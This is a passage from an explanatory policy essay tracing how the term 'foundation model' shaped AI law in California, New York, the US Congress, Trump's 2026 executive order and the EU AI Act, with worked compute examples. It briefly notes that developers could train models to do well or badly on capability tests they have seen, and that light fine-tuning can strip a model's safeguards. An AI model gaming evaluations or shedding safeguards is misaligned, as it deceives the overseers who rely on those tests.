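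Newsom then convened a working group on frontier models, which published its report in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li, a co-director of Stanford HAI, was one of the group's three leaders, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford's CRFM was a lead writer. Senate Bill 53 followed from the report. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as much narrower than its predecessor, with a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency.

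The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), which Newsom signed into law on 29 September, defines a foundation model as an AI model that is "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". The phrase "designed for generality of output" and the word "distinctive" are not in Stanford's definition or Biden's order, but both are in the text that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 and gave up in negotiations that winter. The match is hard to explain except by direct or indirect copying.

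California's definition of "foundation model" omits Parliament's phrase "at scale". Scale appears instead in the definition of "frontier model", which is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure from Biden's order. The count includes any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. A company that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model does not become a "frontier developer", because the term covers only those who use, or intend to use, that much compute themselves.

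Nearly all the duties apply to frontier models. Their developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law only encourages developers of foundation models below the threshold to report incidents, although the legislature noted that such models might pose catastrophic risks in future and might then need further legislation.

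The compute threshold therefore largely determines who must comply, and the term "foundation model" has little effect by itself. It mainly excludes specialised models, such as a hypothetical weather model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Biden's order would have covered such a model, because its reporting requirement applied to "any model".

New York added the term by amendment. Its governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, an amended version that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The bill the legislature first passed, as the New York State Senate published it, applied the compute threshold to any "artificial intelligence model". The amended text, the Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines "foundation model" and "frontier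 model" as California's law does. The change probably had little to do with the merits of Stanford's concept, since the amendment also copied much of the rest of California's law.

### Bills in Congress

Two federal bills from 2026 also define "foundation model". In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill's definition again begins with a model "trained on a broad data set", and adds that the model must be available or in use in interstate or foreign commerce.

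The bill came from the Great American AI Act, a longer draft by the same two members. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If Congress passed that clause, federal definitions would matter more than they do now, and the definitions in California and New York law would matter less.

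The other bill is closer to Stanford's original concern. U.S. Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* in March. It would require the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to write disclosure rules on training data, testing and known limitations. Its definition of "foundation model" combines clauses from Biden's order with the European Parliament's phrase "designed for generality of output".

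| Element | Order 14110, 2023 | California SB 53, 2025 | Transparency bill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Dual-use foundation model | Foundation model | Foundation model |
| Data | Broad | Broad | Broad |
| Self-supervision | Generally | Not mentioned | Generally |
| Parameters | At least tens of billions | No minimum | Generally at least one billion |
| Generality | Applicable across many contexts | Designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks | Designed for general output, and widely applicable, adaptable or varied in output |
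| Danger | Part of the definition | Not in this definition | One of four tests for which companies are covered |
| Compute | 10^26 triggers reporting; 10^23 for biological data | 10^26 makes it a frontier model | 10^26 is another of the four tests |

The bill's other two tests are having more than 10 million monthly users and having more than 10 million monthly downloads. A company needs to meet only one of the four tests, so a popular model could be covered even if it were neither dangerous nor especially large. The test for danger repeats much of the 2023 order but adds risks to consumer protection and civil rights. Companies would have to disclose how their models perform on subjects including hiring, housing, loans, weapons and cyberattacks.

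Under the bill, a covered company that builds on another covered company's model would also have to link to the original model's disclosures and report any significant changes it makes. Stanford had this relationship between models in mind when it chose the word "foundation", and the state laws barely address it. But the bill exempts fully open-source models, even though anyone can build on them.

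### Executive Order 14409

Meanwhile, the federal executive branch dropped the term "foundation model". In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had powerful hacking abilities. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which concerns "covered frontier models" and does not mention foundation models.

The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes "covered". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects government networks, decides which models meet that threshold. Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states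 that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

This category drops the 2023 definition's references to training data, parameters and range of use, and keeps only one of its three dangers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order itself does not define "covered frontier model", and described an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety to AI security. It also noted that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or the agencies set the criteria too narrowly.

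According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, an official said in August that the agencies had finished the framework. But the White House did not plan to publish it, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported, and would say little about its contents except that it does not restrict open models once developers have released them. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models the framework covers among the things the public did not know. So the NSA may well have set a threshold, but nobody outside the process can say what it is.

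In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) called compute "a screen, not a definition of risk", because developers can stay just below a threshold, train more efficiently, or improve a model afterwards with relatively little computing power. Testing a model's abilities directly avoids these problems. De Mooy accepted that some technical details should stay classified but wanted the government to publish the types of capability that trigger a review. Export controls are a precedent, since they have long combined public thresholds, such as encryption key length, with secret methods of assessment.

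*Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, betting that officials were classifying the process to hide their inability to agree on anything better than 10^26 FLOP. His guess is impossible to check because the process is secret. Officials also have an ordinary reason to keep cyber tests secret, since developers could train models to do well or badly on tests they had seen.

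The uncertainty matters more because the scheme may be less voluntary than it sounds. If developers have to cooperate in practice, they need to know which models are covered, preferably before they pay to train one. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, which removed both from public access. Later that month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argued that no developer could now safely refuse to cooperate. The centre is a liberal advocacy group and a critic of the administration, but these events support much of its argument.

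California's law addresses this problem by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition of "frontier model". The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the purposes of the state law, but it can't align them with a classified threshold.

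## What changed when the model became the thing regulated

California and the EU chose different terms and thresholds, but before anyone knows how people will use a model, both now impose duties on the company that trains it. The AI Act's original approach was to judge AI by its sector and intended use, which Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace to a Commission white paper of February 2020. GPT-3, which had no intended purpose, came out that June. The Commission kept the approach in its 2021 proposal anyway, which Boine and Rolnick attribute to path dependence, the tendency of earlier decisions to constrain later ones. They also think legislators had older software in mind, such as COMPAS, a statistical program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. A program like that has a single use, so a regulator can judge how well and how fairly it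 performs.

The Act still assesses systems this way, but a second set of rules now applies when a developer releases a model. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025) describes the result as regulating systems by their risks and models by their capabilities. Gstrein and colleagues call this a shift from reactive to proactive governance. They report that Parliament hoped to deal with harms such as language bias early in development, whatever the final application.

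### Who can prevent which harms

Some defects are easiest for a model's developer to fix. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, gives the example of a language model that occasionally repeats personal data from its training text. The developer can look for this and reduce it by adjusting the training or adding filters, while a company that rents access to the model usually cannot see the training data.

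A dispute in Italy shows what can happen when a regulator acts only on the finished product. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, partly because of the personal data OpenAI had used for training. OpenAI restored the service after giving users more information and control. But according to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), it did not say publicly whether it had removed the data from the model.

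Parliament had cited the weak bargaining position of downstream companies, and in December 2023 Stanford CRFM agreed, calling it "myopic" to place all the burdens on them. Large developers are also few enough for one office to supervise. Teichmann, following the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, suggests that the EU gave the Commission this supervisory role because of the EU's experience with data protection law, where Ireland's regulator had in effect set the pace of enforcement for all of Europe.

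France, Germany and Italy had argued against regulating models because the risks lie in how models are used, and a Chinese case supports their argument. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material for profit. They had built the app on another company's language model, and argued that the ability to write sexual content was inherent in that model. The court looked instead at what they had added, including the standing instructions they gave the model and how they configured its safety limits. Sun and colleagues describe the fault as lying with the system the two had built, so a rule aimed at the model's developer would have missed the people responsible.

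Developers also cannot foresee every use. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues point out that if a developer tuned a separate version of its model for each high-risk use it could predict, the model would no longer be general-purpose. A hospital can test a diagnostic tool on its own patients, but the model's developer cannot do that for every hospital. AI agents, which carry out changing tasks with little supervision, make prediction even harder. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that agents shift much of the risk to deployment choices and fit neither the Act's high-risk category nor its category for models.

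These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different duties. Only the developer can document the training data, and only the hospital can check how its doctors use the results. The hard cases are duties that need both kinds of knowledge, such as Parliament's 2023 requirement to mitigate foreseeable risks to fundamental rights. A developer can measure whether its model writes weaker job references for women, but the effect on women depends on whether employers rely on those references.

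### The teacher and the chatbot

The two sets of rules fit together poorly when a teacher marks students' work with a general chatbot, an example Lenhart and colleagues take from later work by Boine and Rolnick. The AI Act treats grading as a high-risk use, and it gives the provider's duties to anyone who makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose. Read literally, the Act could require a teacher or school to carry out risk management and write technical documentation for software somebody else built.

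The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, would often shift that burden back to the chatbot company. Under paragraph 12, if a company presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. The company would then already be the provider of a high-risk system, and the school would be a deployer, with lighter duties such as overseeing the results and keeping logs.

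But even if the company clearly excludes grading in all its materials, a teacher who uses the chatbot for grading has arguably changed its purpose, and the original problem returns. The exclusion shifts the burden of compliance from the company to the teacher, who is much less able to meet it.

According to abeldantas, in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, large developers object that paragraph 12 would make almost every general-purpose system high-risk. The writer, a member of the European Commission's advisory forum on the Act, replies that companies can avoid this by genuinely limiting high-risk uses, just as they already train models to refuse requests for help with bombs. The comparison is weak, because a request for bomb-making instructions is usually easy to recognise, while a request to mark an essay looks the same whether or not the mark counts.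 That difference is crucial in the Commission's draft examples for education, which separate grading that counts towards a final evaluation from feedback that students use only for practice.

However, Paragraph 12 requires a company to describe its limits on use clearly and consistently, not to build technical barriers. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes the excluded use. The French draft of 2022 had a similar condition, that providers exclude high-risk uses in good faith. DLA Piper (2026) thinks the new test may be hard to meet, since many companies advertise their systems for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

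The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and the Commission is preparing separate guidance on who becomes a provider. The high-risk rules for education do not apply until December 2027. Utrecht University's *High-risk AI* tells staff that the university is only a deployer when it buys ready-made tools for its own use, but becomes a provider if it adapts a tool in a way that changes its purpose or risk. The university's wording does not clearly cover a lecturer who uses an unaltered tool for a new purpose.

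### Mostly a duty to disclose

Most of the duties on model developers require much less foresight than this. When the Act entered into force in August 2024, Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, in *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, sorted its requirements for general-purpose AI models. They recorded whether each requirement obliged a developer to disclose information or take some other action, and whether disclosures went to governments, downstream companies or the public. They also recorded which developers each requirement covered, separating models with systemic risk from the rest and open models from closed ones.

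They counted 25 requirements. Most were disclosures to governments or downstream companies, often of the same information to both. The only public disclosure was the summary of training data. Models without systemic risk had one substantive requirement, which concerned copyright. The other substantive requirements applied mainly to models with systemic risk.

The researchers applied the same method to Parliament's 2023 text and to a proposal that CRFM published that December, during the final negotiations. CRFM offered the proposal as a compromise rather than its ideal law. It would require every developer to register its models and publish a report on their data, computing power, energy use, capabilities, risks and test results. CRFM judged that most items would cost developers little, not counting legal costs. Models with a demonstrated impact on society would face further requirements,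 including independent audits and a way for outsiders to report harm.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | CRFM, December 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience for disclosures | The public | The public | Governments and downstream companies |
| Tiers | One | Two | Two |
| Main test for the upper tier | None | Demonstrated impact | Training compute |

The final Act included neither the access for independent auditors nor the outside reports of harm that CRFM had proposed. Since outsiders see so little, the value of most disclosures depends on whether the small AI Office reads and acts on them.

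CRFM was not a neutral judge of the Act, because it had named the category being regulated, advised legislators on the law, and written one of the three texts it compared. This matters little for the count of 25, which anyone can check against the Act, but it matters more for CRFM's claim that all three definitions closely follow Stanford's, since the final Act requires neither part of the original definition.

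### Three models, seven tests

The differences are easier to see with particular models. Take a text model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of varied text. Six operations per parameter per token gives

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on the same text, needs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

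The third model uses as much compute as the smaller text model but can only transcribe speech.

| Category | 7 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters | Speech transcription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford: foundation model | Yes | Yes | Debatable |
| Parliament: foundation model | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| AI Act: general-purpose AI model | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Act: systemic risk | No | Yes | No |
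| Order 14110: dual-use foundation model | No, too small | Only if dangerous | No |
| California: foundation model | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| California: frontier model | No | No | No |

The small model would have fallen outside the American order's category even if it had been very good at designing weapons, because it has too few parameters. The large model could have met the definition, but its training used only about a third of the compute that would have required a report. To count as a frontier model in California, it would need about 42 trillion training tokens instead of the 15 trillion it used.

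The transcription model's status is debatable under Stanford's definition, which depends on what developers could adapt a model to do, because they might adapt this one to translate or to identify speakers. The EU's guidelines exclude it because its abilities are too narrow, and they exclude models that only generate music or sharpen images for the same reason. They give little help with text models that can do many tasks but do them badly. Lenhart and colleagues note that the Commission never explained what "competently" means, and that incompetence in humans is often a reason to regulate them.

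### What compute can and cannot show

Lenhart and colleagues share De Mooy's concern that developers can stay just below a compute threshold or train more efficiently. They add that developers can distil a large model by training a smaller one to imitate it, and the smaller one may stay below the threshold. They also object that California's count may leave out the compute a model uses to reason after its release.

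One argument for using compute is that developers know how much they have used before they release a model, and nobody has to agree first on a test of the model's abilities. Legislators have allowed for some of the measure's weaknesses by giving the Commission the power to designate models and by requiring a yearly review in California. The Commission can also revise the 10^23 figure in its guidelines without amending the Act.

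The worked examples suggest that most developers have limited incentive to stay below a threshold. To escape the EU's upper tier, the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would have to cut its training compute by more than 70%. The lost capability would probably outweigh the savings on compliance, so the incentive should matter mainly to developers close to the threshold. Distillation is a bigger problem. The 7-billion-parameter model would need about 240 trillion tokens to reach the upper tier, so a small model will hardly ever reach it through compute, however capable distillation makes it. The Commission would have to notice the model and designate it.

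Compute also has little to do with Stanford's original worry about inherited flaws, since BERT, a leading example in 2021, falls far below even the EU's lower threshold. Bias and privacy violations occur in models of every size. CRFM's proposed measures, such as the numbers of customers, users and downstream applications, would identify widely used models much better. But those numbers grow only after release, which is too late if the model can help someone make a weapon. Compute is therefore a reasonable early warning of dangerous abilities, but a regulator concerned with inherited flaws should count users and products.

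### Who answers for a modified model

All these rules assume that people can tell where a model ends and the system around it begins. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and manually collected more than 80 definitions from laws, standards and policy documents. Across both searches, they found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, with some double counting. The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model without first defining an AI model.

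According to the review, most official definitions trace back to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and through it to a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In the OECD's 2019 work, a model was a representation of the outside world that a system used. By 2024, the term could also mean the component that turns inputs into outputs. The OECD said its definition of an AI system did not address liability, but the EU needs the distinction between models and systems to decide who must comply.

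Practical problems arise when one company changes another's model. Under the Commission's guideline, the company making the change generally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 7-billion-parameter model, that means training on more than 5 trillion further tokens. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens would use about 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP, or one part in 150,000 of the original compute. Yet Sun and colleagues cite evidence that light fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. A company that did this would normally not have the duties of a model provider, and the original developer could fairly say that it had not made the change. Rules on high-risk systems might still apply, but only if someone used the altered model for a high-risk purpose.

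Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as its trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. Standing instructions and searchable databases would then be part of the system, while small trained add-ons that adjust the parameters would be part of the model. This would make it clearer what a company had changed, though the researchers accept that it does not settle how much change creates a new model. It also would not completely separate duties for models from duties for systems. The EU's code of practice lists input and output filters among the ways to make a model safer, but most filters are part of the system under this definition.

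### How much the term itself changed

Stanford's wording clearly passed into Parliament's text, Biden's order and later American laws and bills. Its influence on what the rules require is much harder to establish, because ChatGPT became popular just as legislators were adopting the term.

The Council's drafts show that governments had seen the gap in the Act a year before ChatGPT's release, although Boine and Rolnick write that European policymakers recognised it afterwards. The duties governments drafted in 2022 were easier to avoid than those Parliament adopted in 2023. ChatGPT is the most likely reason for the difference, since it made the technology familiar and urgent to people who would never have read the Stanford report. The term "foundation model" may have helped Parliament explain why a model needed its own rules, but the timing makes it impossible to separate the two effects.

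The cases where policymakers did without the term are better evidence. The EU replaced it in November 2023 and still imposed duties on model developers. Trump's 2026 order set up testing for powerful models without using the term, and California's vetoed 2024 bill relied on compute and cost alone. In Britain and the United States, the concern with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control came mostly from debates about security and AI safety. Those debates explain the compute thresholds and the preference for "frontier" better than Stanford's definition does.

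The term's main lasting effect may be that it helped separate the model from the system in law. The Council's drafts had called both a "system", and the compromise of November 2023 dropped Parliament's word "foundation" but kept "model". CRFM's researchers may have influenced these laws as much as their term did, since they advised the EU's negotiators and one of them was a lead writer of the report behind California's law. Without the term, the EU would probably still have regulated OpenAI and its competitors, but as providers of general-purpose systems, with less distinct rules for the models inside them.
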